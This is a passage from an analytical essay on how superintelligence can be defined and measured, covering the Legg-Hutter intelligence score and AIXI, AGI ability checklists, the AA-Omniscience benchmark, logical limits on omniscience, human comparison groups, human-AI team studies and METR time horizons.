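where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, which serves as a measure of complexity. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a very short program can print it. Nearly every string of a trillion coin tosses is complex, because no program much shorter than the string itself will produce it.

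The factor 2^(−*K*) is the weight of each environment. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would add up to infinity. A system also needs breadth to score well. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very badly, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing useful in the others.

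Legg and Hutter defend their weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on it. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then gives 58. An agent that doesn't know what kind of environment it is in must constantly make guesses like this, so a test should reward it for trying simple guesses first.

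*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. I think this is a good objection for anyone setting a goal. Occam's razor is advice about which explanation to believe, but in the score it determines how much each task counts. A hospital that wants a machine to plan its operations already knows which environment the machine will face. But that environment has almost no weight in the score, because describing it would take an enormous program.

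### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already defined the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possibility and giving each one the weight 2^(−*K*). After each observation, it raises the weights of the environments that made the observation likely and lowers the others. It then considers everything that could happen after each action and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI gets the highest score more or less by construction, because its starting probabilities are the same weights used to calculate the score.

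No computer can run AIXI exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every string. If one could, then a program perhaps only a few thousand bits long could go through all strings in order, compute *K* for each, and print the first one whose *K* is more than a million bits. But by the definition of *K*, no program of under a million bits can print that string, so the program for computing *K* can't exist. Even if it did, AIXI would still have to examine every possible future before each move, which is hopeless in practice.

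The score also contains *K*, so it has the same problem. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a longer calculation gets closer to the true value without ever reaching it. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by generating random programs, running the agent in the environments those programs describe and averaging the results. One could also build weaker versions of AIXI that improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues warn that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains in intelligence.

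A high score is also a strange goal, because AIXI starts out knowing nothing specific about our world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, since agents that start with substantial knowledge of Earth do better here. Genewein and colleagues reasonably reply to this kind of comparison that AIXI is a learning method, so it should be compared with the method used to train a language model, or else the trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data.

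Nobody knows what a human would score, either. Legg and Hutter thought that people might do no better than some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from the human senses. If so, a system could score far above us and still be useless at nearly everything we care about. The formula specifies which tasks count only by including a vast number that no person has ever attempted or would want to.

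### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the program that describes chess is one word long. To give *K* a definite value, theorists therefore choose a reference machine, a universal computer that reads strings of bits as programs.

The choice of reference machine can change the weights greatly, though for many other purposes it hardly matters. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter, a translating program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits. That is negligible for something billions of bits long. But the score uses *K* as an exponent, so a change of *c* bits can multiply or divide a weight by 2*ᶜ*, which is about a million for 20 bits.

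Changing *K* by even two bits can reverse a ranking. Suppose only two environments matter, *x* and *y*. Agent A earns 0.9 in *x* and 0.2 in *y*, while agent B earns 0.3 in *x* and 0.8 in *y*. On one reference machine, *K* is 1 for *x* and 3 for *y*, so the weights are 1/2 and 1/8, and A ranks higher. On another machine, the values of *K* are swapped, and B ranks higher.

| *K*(*x*) and *K*(*y*) | Agent A | Agent B |
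|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.475 | 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.25 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.2125 | 0.3 × 1/8 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4375 |

Neither the agents nor the rewards they earn anywhere have changed, but A is clearly more intelligent on one machine and B on the other.

Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machines were simple. Without that restriction, the effect can be large. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score as close as you like to the maximum. Under some reference machines, an AIXI built for a different one scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1.

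One can construct an environment in which the first action this AIXI takes leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If this environment gets 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI earns nothing in it, while any agent that takes a different first action gets an overall score above 0.99. Every other computable environment still has some weight, so the new score satisfies the formal conditions as well as the old one did.

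Hutter had proved that no agent can beat AIXI in one environment without doing worse than it in another, a guarantee that seemed to hold on any reference machine. Leike and Hutter also undermined this guarantee by showing that it holds for every agent, however stupid, because there is always a computable environment that rewards exactly what that agent does.

One can object that these weights are rigged, and Leike and Hutter agree that the reference machines behind them are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. They describe how Markus Müller studied how easily universal machines can simulate one another, hoping to find a stable set of probabilities for the machines, but no such set exists. We could instead require that the reference machine be easy to simulate on a machine we already consider simple, but then we have to choose that machine. *Nonparametric General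 Reinforcement Learning* (2016) runs into the same problem.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, respond to this in their paper on the path from AGI to superintelligence. They write that theorists often regard the choice of machine as irrelevant in the limit, because of the fixed-length interpreter, but concede that it may matter in practice. As a remedy, they suggest training a system on as much data from interesting sources as possible. They also say they don't use the score literally. If all computable tasks are too many, they would restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight.

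The argument from interpreters doesn't answer Leike and Hutter, whose examples all work within the fixed-length limit. Restricting the tasks does answer them, but it requires somebody to decide which data are interesting and which tasks people care about. The main attraction of the formula was that nobody had to make those choices. In effect, though, the choice of reference machine already set priorities among tasks, in a form that nobody could read.

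The score still supports the view that machine intelligence is a continuum, which is what Genewein and colleagues use it for. Their definition of superintelligence requires superhuman ability across "virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". That scope is much more useful, but it needs a list of the tasks and domains it covers.

### Lists of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, the paper adapts Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities, for machines. Psychologists built up the classification by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well.

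Hendrycks and colleagues divide cognition into ten domains worth 10 points each and define AGI as a score of 100%. Each domain contains narrower abilities with sample tasks, which anyone can try on a system by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues applied the scheme to two OpenAI models.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
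| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's minds | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information over a short time | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
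| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its total doesn't tell us how today's best systems would score. The scores for individual abilities are more interesting than the total. Between the two models, mathematics rose from 4 points to the full 10, while the ability to learn something new and retain it stayed at zero. A developer could use this table to decide what to work on next, but couldn't do that with the phrase "smarter than humans".

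The ten domains have equal weights to encourage breadth, but that is still a choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage. It gets nine points for these two domains together, even though speed doesn't make up for being unable to retain anything new. Reynolds asks whether such a system is generally intelligent at all.

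Changing the weights wouldn't fully solve this, because adding up the scores also causes problems. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an ordinary average and proposes measuring coherence across the abilities instead. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth gets 90% on an ordinary average, but zero on a geometric average, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. For a claim about "virtually all" tasks, the simplest solution is probably to require a minimum score in every domain, so that a surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in another.

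The list also leaves out the body. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical abilities such as motor skills and touch, on the grounds that they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the omission to its source, a version of the theory by the psychologist Kevin McGrew with 16 broad abilities, and counts six physical or sensory ones that Hendrycks and colleagues removed. (McGrew is one of their co-authors, so presumably he didn't mind.)

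*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half of its score for generality to a single sensory and motor domain, and the other half to an average of four kinds of reasoning. A machine that reasons perfectly but has no body gets 0.5 on that scale. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, it need not lose any points for lacking a body. The two scales reflect different views of what "general" should include, and no experiment on the machine could show which view is right.

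Specialised knowledge is missing too. The tests cover what most well-educated people have come across, so they include the Congress of Vienna but not how to price a bond or set a broken wrist. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't predict how much work a system could automate. A list of jobs would fill this gap, and OpenAI's old definition of AGI, which refers to "economically valuable work", suggests one. Goldfeder and colleagues object that new kinds of work keep appearing, so examiners would never finish. That seems manageable, because examiners could test against the jobs that existed on a given date.

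Goldfeder and colleagues raise a more serious objection to all human-centred lists, that useful tasks may lie beyond anything people can do. In chess, for example, even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is poor by the standard of an ordinary program. This matters particularly for superintelligence because scores on the ability list stop at 100%, so a system that passes every test gets the same score as one a thousand times better. Some items, such as recognising letters, also leave hardly any room to be better than a well-educated adult. The list can therefore show that a system falls short of superintelligence, but not that it has reached it.

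The deepest problem is that test scores may tell us less about a machine's other abilities than about a person's. People's scores on different mental tests tend to go together. Someone who does well at verbal analogies will probably do better than average at number puzzles, and also at jobs that involve neither, so a few hours of testing can tell us something about thousands of untested tasks. Legg and Hutter pointed out in 2007 that this might not hold for a machine, which could consist of separate programs for shape puzzles, number sequences and so on, get a respectable IQ score and be next to useless at anything else. Modern language models are far less crude than that, but their abilities are uneven, which is a reason to test them on the tasks themselves instead of inferring their performance from a handful of scores.

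The same evidence can therefore lead to opposite verdicts. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He checked it against several families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed under a definition based only on task performance. It failed under definitions based on a profile of human abilities or on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and the evidence was insufficient under an economic definition. He did all the scoring himself, and others might score differently, but the results suggest that people who want to declare that AGI has been reached can improve their chances by choosing what the definition requires.

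### Stored facts, finding out and recognising gaps

General knowledge was one of the ten domains on that list, and GPT-5 scored nine points out of ten on it. The tasks include knowing what happens when you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Developers who talk about superintelligence have something more ambitious in mind, at the extreme a system that knows everything. That could mean knowing things the way a good reference librarian does. She knows many facts by heart, can find out what she doesn't know, and can tell when she needs to.

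A machine can have one of these abilities without the others. A model with no internet connection may have memorised a great deal but has no way to find out the rest, and a search engine can index billions of pages without detecting which are wrong. Legg and Hutter asked whether a library contains knowledge and, if so, whether it is intelligent. They concluded that what matters is whether the knowledge can be used.

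How well a system can look things up depends partly on what it already knows. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, observe that a model has to understand the context and the acronyms in a question before it can search efficiently. A person who has never heard of monetary policy, for example, won't get far by searching for "MPC minutes" and may get results about music production.

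*AA-Omniscience* presents a benchmark of the same name from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which tests a model's stored facts and its recognition of gaps in its knowledge. The 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and mathematics, and the humanities and social sciences. An AI agent wrote them from authoritative sources. The models have no access to search or other tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

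Most benchmarks report the share of correct answers, which encourages guessing, since a guess might be right and costs nothing if it's wrong. Jackson and colleagues subtract the wrong answers instead:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

The index runs from −100 to 100. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. A second model gets 20 right and 10 wrong, and leaves the other 70 unanswered. The first model gives twice as many correct answers, but its index is −20 and the second's is +10. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right. Here it would be 100% for the first model and 12.5% for the second.

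When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had an index above zero, the score a model would get by refusing to answer every question. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, and answered 36% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 each answered slightly more correctly, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. These figures imply that GPT-5 answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly, which gives it an index of roughly −10.

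All of these models now have successors, so the scores don't measure what AI knows today. They do show how much a model's score can depend on what a test counts as knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 90% of the marks for general knowledge, but it scored 39% on these questions, which only an expert in the field would be expected to answer. Jackson and colleagues also tested questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough, so 39% is not an estimate of the share of all facts that GPT-5 knew.

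The weights matter here as well. Models from three different companies led in the six subject areas, so there was no single answer to which of them knew the most. The penalty for a wrong answer is another choice. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *w* points and a refusal scores 0, then a model that is right with probability *q* should answer only when

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *w* > 0, or in other words *q* > *w* / (1 + *w*).

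With the benchmark's penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. That may be fine for a pub quiz, but a doctor's question about a dose might deserve a penalty of 99, in which case the model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

### Why nothing can know everything

No benchmark score could show that a system knows everything, for several independent reasons. The most abstract one concerns the word "everything".

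The philosopher Patrick Grim argued in 1984 that there is no set of all truths. Suppose there were one, and pick any truth in it, such as that snow is white. For each collection that can be formed from the set's members, it is either true that the collection contains the truth about snow or true that it doesn't. These truths are all different because they are about different collections, so there are at least as many truths as collections. But the mathematician Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that any set, even an infinite one, has more such collections than members. (A set with three members has eight, counting the empty one and the whole set.) The set of all truths would therefore have to contain more truths than it contains, which is impossible.

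Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion defending the idea of an all-knowing God, replied that someone might know every truth even if the truths don't form a set. He may be right, but his reply is less useful to a developer who is asked what percentage of all truths a system knows. If there is no set of all truths, there is no total to divide by, so the claim "our system knows 99% of everything" has no definite meaning.

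A developer might narrow the required knowledge to something more orderly, such as all truths about whole numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, covers ordinary arithmetic and could be listed by a computer, then it can't prove all of these truths. He constructed a statement that is true exactly when the axioms can't prove it. One can add that statement as a new axiom, but the enlarged set still leaves some truths about whole numbers unproved.

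Alan Turing found a related limit five years later, in what is now called the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run for ever, and no checker can always tell which. For any proposed checker, a programmer can write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong about that program. A cleverer machine can deal with many more cases than we can, but it will still miss some.

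Genewein and colleagues put both results in a table of fundamental limits on superintelligence, which they describe as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". As far as anyone knows, people are under the same limits, so neither result shows that machines can't surpass us. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate, but few people in the field agree, and there is no known case of a mathematician who can solve the halting problem.

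Prediction also has more everyday limits. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, halving the error in today's measurements extends the useful forecast by only two days. Extending it by a year would require halving the error about 182 times, which means measuring roughly 10⁵⁵ times more precisely. Greater intelligence can't make up for measurements that lack this precision. Genewein and colleagues add that simulation won't always help, because the only way to find out what some complex systems will do, including economies and living organisms, may be to wait and watch.

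Finally, some plain facts were never recorded. There was a definite number of fish in the North Sea at noon on 1 March 1650, subject to what counts as a fish, but nobody counted them and any traces they left have long since disappeared. Other unrecorded facts, such as the number of books in your neighbour's house, can still be found by going and looking. A system can learn those only by getting access to the world, which people may refuse.

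### What general knowledge can reasonably mean

These limits do not affect the modest reading of general knowledge, the ability to do useful work in most fields. This reading can be made fairly precise with a published list of fields and, for each field, the questions that people have answered or could answer with existing instruments and records. A system has general knowledge if it answers such questions at least as accurately as the people it is compared with, using a stated amount of time, money and access to sources, and declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong.

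Examiners could test this by drawing fresh questions from every field, so that nobody can memorise them. They should run the test with and without search, because a system that does well only with search is still useful, but its buyers need to know about the limitation. They should include some questions that have no known answer, where the correct response is to say so. They should also require a minimum score in each field, as with the ability list, because extra marks in chemistry don't help a client with a legal problem.

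Someone still has to choose the list of fields, and a list leaves a lot out. Jackson and colleagues picked their six areas, which together account for 44% of American wages, partly for their economic importance. A system could score 100 on the Omniscience Index without knowing anything about farming, plumbing or how to run a restaurant kitchen.

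## Whom the system must surpass, and by how much

Suppose a system translates Finnish into English badly but intelligibly. It does better than nearly all adults, because few know any Finnish, but worse than nearly all professional Finnish-to-English translators. Whether it surpasses humans at this task depends on which humans we compare it with.

Definitions of superintelligence use at least five comparison groups: the median person, the best individual expert, a large organisation, all of humanity, and people who have AI to help them. Each group is harder to surpass than the one before it on most tasks, but not all.

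### From the median adult to all of humanity

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes five levels for grading AI systems by how many people they outperform. An "emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled human. A "competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper defines artificial superintelligence as a general system at the top level, and it places the ChatGPT of September 2023 at the lowest level.

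These percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so the Finnish system would be compared with people who know Finnish. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions and tools as the AI. That works well for abilities everyone has, such as remembering a list. For a specialised skill, though, the median member of the sample may score close to zero.

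In their 2026 paper on the path from AGI to ASI, Genewein and colleagues define AGI as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the "competent" level, which is based on the median skilled adult. On a task that few people can do, the median skilled adult is far better than the median adult, so a system could meet their definition of AGI and still fall short of the "competent" level.

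The top level has a different problem, because it doesn't require any margin. A system that was only slightly better than the world's best person at each task would qualify, and it could lose that status whenever somebody improved. It's also unclear what "outperforms" means when results vary. Morris and colleagues put Deep Blue and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, only at the 99th percentile, although both won matches against players at the very top of their games, possibly because each program also lost a game in its match.

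Other definitions require an enormous margin. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a survey of such definitions, includes one by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Nobody has a scale that measures the intelligence of both mice and humans, so nobody can tell whether a system has reached that margin.

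A number of people is a better unit. We can picture an AI "as good at chemistry as a thousand chemists working for a year" and, with enough chemists, we could test whether a system met that standard. OpenAI has made similar comparisons. In 2023 it forecast AI that could carry out as much productive activity as one of today's largest corporations, and its 2024 scale of progress towards AGI ended with AI that can do the work of an organisation. Fortune (2024) asked where superintelligence belonged on that scale, since OpenAI had described it as more intelligent than all humans combined.

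An organisation can outperform an individual because it does more work or because it does harder work. A supermarket chain achieves a great deal, mostly by having many people do ordinary jobs at the same time. A million copies of a competent clerk might match it without being able to do anything a clerk can't. Designing a new aircraft engine is different, because no single engineer could do it in a lifetime.

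A group is also not always better than its best member. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against more than 50,000 people, who voted over the internet on each of their moves. So a large, loosely organised group can be an easier chess opponent than one expert.

On the fourth rung, *Keep the Future Human* (2023) compares dealing with a superintelligence to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation. Its standard is the collective expertise of humanity, which could mean what people achieve together now or what they could achieve if they all cooperated. The first is a much lower standard, because the whole of humanity has never worked together on one problem. The second has no obvious limit, since people who cooperated for long enough might build a superintelligence themselves.

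### Tens of thousands of experts for ten years

Genewein and colleagues give the most detailed definition any developer's researchers have published, and it addresses most of these difficulties. They require an ASI to be superhuman at virtually all tasks of human interest, which excludes AlphaGo and the protein-folding system AlphaFold because each is superhuman in only one domain. An ASI must also outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all of these tasks, and it may itself consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

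They define a group's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve, drawing on the whole human population. If a task is best left to one brilliant person, the group leaves it to that person. The 50,000 chess players would have let the strongest among them choose every move, so the third rung can never be lower than the second.

To make "large" more concrete, they say that an ASI must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and cultural artefacts (such as textbooks) available in 2010. That many experts would roughly make up an entire specialised research field or a large corporation.

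This definition answers more of the five questions than any of the developers' own. It specifies the comparison group and the resources those people have. It also replaces "greatly" and "vastly" with a margin, because a system that beats a whole research field is far ahead of any single member. However, it doesn't put a number on "reliably" or limit the machine's resources, so a system that needed all the electricity in Europe to solve one problem could still qualify.

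The paper's own summary sets a looser standard, requiring a system that outperforms groups of thousands of experts working for years, which could mean a tenth as many people for a third of the time. Genewein and colleagues also concede that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, would arguably be a form of superintelligence. They place it between their AGI and their ASI and don't name it. That is reasonable in a paper about a continuum, but a developer with such a system could claim to have reached superintelligence and cite the paper in support.

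### Why the technology stops at 2010

People become more capable as their tools improve. An engineer with a computer can do calculations that would have taken a room full of people in 1930. If the comparison group always has the latest technology, the standard rises every year, and a system that passes one year could fail the next without having changed.

Genewein and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it to do the task. No system could be superhuman on those terms, which they call clearly against the spirit of the word. They therefore limit the group to 2010 technology and ten years, which they consider too little to build a superintelligence first. History supports them, at least for real groups, since far more than twenty thousand people worked on computing between 2010 and 2020 without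 building one.

The frozen date excludes today's AI from the comparison group, but the group could still build narrower AI tools. DeepMind published AlphaZero, which taught itself to play superhuman chess, in 2017, and presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of most proteins very accurately, in 2020. Both teams relied on chips that many other people had developed, so it's hard to say how much of this work the hypothetical experts could repeat. If they could repeat it, a system would have to predict protein shapes better than AlphaFold 2 to surpass them, not just better than biologists with 2010 laboratories.

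It also makes the comparison impossible to carry out. Nobody can hire twenty thousand experts, take away everything invented since 2010 and make them forget what has been discovered since then. On the four tests, the definition mostly settles which cases count but does badly on checking. The best substitute is probably to see whether a system can solve a problem that a large field has worked on for a decade without success. A system that did so would have outdone the field on only one problem, and someone may have noticed that problem only because the system happened to solve it.

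### People who use AI themselves

Another possible standard is human obsolescence, under which a system is superintelligent when people can add nothing to what it does. Its attractions are that nobody has to choose a date or the size of a group, and that it concerns something that matters directly to people, whether there is still any point in their helping.

OpenAI's April 2026 definition, as reported in The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, resembles it in comparing the system with the smartest humans assisted by AI. OpenAI doesn't say which AI they would use, though that greatly affects how hard they are to surpass.

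Suppose the AI helping the people is the same system they are being compared with. The people can always hand in its answer unchanged, so if they use it in the best possible way, the team does at least as well as the AI alone. The AI can then tie with the team but never beat it, so no system can satisfy OpenAI's definition. A system could still meet the standard of human obsolescence, which only requires a tie.

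In practice, however, *A* can exceed *T*, because people sometimes overrule a correct answer. But then a system can qualify because its users make mistakes. If OpenAI means an older or weaker AI, the definition makes sense again, but someone has to specify how old or how weak. If the assistant is the previous year's best model, each new model might qualify in turn, and the smartest humans would get a better assistant each time.

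### What happens when people and AI work together

Chess gave the first evidence that people can improve the play of a machine that is already better than they are. Between 2005 and 2008, organisers held "freestyle" tournaments open to teams of people and computers, known as centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that the centaurs outperformed both the best humans and the best machines. Their players said they could tell where their own strengths lay, even though the program was superhuman. According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), the engine was meant to calculate and check tactics while the person contributed strategic judgement and longer-term plans.

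Those engines had surpassed every human player, yet people could still help them. A machine may therefore overtake the best individual years before it becomes too good for anyone to help. The tournaments took place nearly twenty years ago, though, so they don't show whether anyone could help a current engine. Shoresh simulated human-machine teams by combining Maia, a program that imitates human moves, with Leela, a much stronger program that learned by playing against itself. He found a high potential for such teams to do better than either program alone, but only "in principle", and the simulation didn't account for human tiredness or stubbornness.

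Researchers have run hundreds of experiments outside chess, but people often confuse two of the possible results. If *T* is higher than *H*, the AI has helped the person, which researchers call augmentation. They call the result synergy only if *T* is higher than both *H* and *A*. Most experiments never test the AI alone, so they can show augmentation but not synergy.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on human-AI teams in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners working alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, the people alone 55% and the team 69%.

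*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the average hides a large difference between teams. Teams beat both partners by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was the stronger partner, but fell 0.54 below the AI when the AI was stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that teams showed losses when making decisions and gains when creating content, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 found no overall effect.

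Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the exercise with experiments on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average team would beat about 70% of people working alone if scores follow a bell curve. But in the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

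Teams still showed no synergy on average, even with better AI and almost entirely different studies. The result is less solid than the number of papers suggests, because fewer than one in ten results included the AI working alone, the experiments varied enormously, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated pipeline. Choosing the better partner after seeing the scores also favours whichever one was lucky, which makes teams look somewhat worse than they are.

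The losses occur when people trust a wrong answer because it comes from an impressive system, or reject a right one because they don't understand it. In an experiment described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that people grow less vigilant after seeing many accurate outputs in a row, so they may supervise a better system less carefully.

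People may still have something to contribute. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks, although they warn that something else about those experiments may explain the difference. A team that fails under one arrangement might succeed under another, so showing that people are obsolete would require ruling out every arrangement.

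The evidence also weakens both definitions because whether people can improve a system is a poor measure of how capable it is. The system that was right 73% of the time did better alone than with human partners, so on one reading it already met OpenAI's condition at that task, at least against those participants. Yet it was still wrong more than a quarter of the time. A better screen layout might have raised the team to 75%, and the system would then have stopped meeting the condition without having changed. Whether people can improve a system is still worth knowing, particularly for anyone deciding whether to keep a doctor involved.

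DeepMind's definition is better in this respect, because the experts' performance doesn't depend on the system under test. But it sets a standard so high that current measurements fall far short of it.

### How far away 400 million hours is

Some arithmetic gives an idea of the distance. Take "tens of thousands" to be 20,000 people, each working 2,000 hours a year for ten years:

20,000 × 10 × 2,000 = 400,000,000 hours.

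One person would need 200,000 years to work that long, which is about forty times as long as writing has existed.

AI researchers often describe a system by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The experts' project is 25 million times as long as a 16-hour task, so a time horizon of 16 hours would have to double about 24.6 times to reach it.

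METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put it at roughly four months. The table shows how long the doublings would take at each rate for three groups: the 20,000 experts, a smaller group that would fit the paper's looser summary, and a group near the top of "tens of thousands".

| Group | Hours of work | Doublings from 16 hours | At one every 4 months | At one every 89 days |
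|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 experts for 3 years | 12 million | 19.5 | 6.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 20,000 experts for 10 years | 400 million | 24.6 | 8.2 years | 6.0 years |
| 90,000 experts for 10 years | 1.8 billion | 26.7 | 8.9 years | 6.5 years |

The largest project is 150 times the size of the smallest, but at a given growth rate, reaching that size takes only about two years longer. With growth this fast, the exact size of the group matters far less than the assumption that the growth continues.

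This shows how far DeepMind's standard is beyond what anyone can measure, but it doesn't forecast when superintelligence will arrive. The published horizons are for a 50% success rate, which few people would call "reliably", and they come mostly from software tasks. More fundamentally, a project for 20,000 people isn't equivalent to a 200,000-year task for one person, because the group divides the work and most members probably work on pieces that take days or months.

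How the work divides could therefore matter more than the total amount. If a project consisted of 25 million independent 16-hour pieces, a system that could reliably do each piece could complete the project without a longer time horizon, given enough computers. But if each piece depended on the one before, a mistake in the first week could ruin everything after it, and success on 16-hour tasks would be very weak evidence that the system could complete the project.

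## What persistent operation requires

Persistence can mean that a service is always available, that an agent works unattended for a long time, or that a system keeps learning and remembering while in use. These are different achievements. For example, Britain's speaking clock has answered callers day and night since 1936 without learning anything. A student can learn a great deal despite sleeping for a third of the day.

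Developers have largely delivered availability, which engineers measure as

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to repair).

A service that fails once every 1,000 hours and takes an hour to restore is available 99.9% of the time and down for just under nine hours a year. The big chatbots have outages, but they usually answer questions at any hour. Nobody would call a system superintelligent for being available, and the model does no work for a user between requests.

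Agents working unattended can complete some well-specified software tasks that would take a person days, but they do much worse on messier work. Continual learning is still mostly a research problem.

### How METR measures time horizons

The usual measure of unattended work is the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates instead. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, inside a harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts. A program marks the results, and METR fits a curve of the form

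success(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*₅₀)^β),

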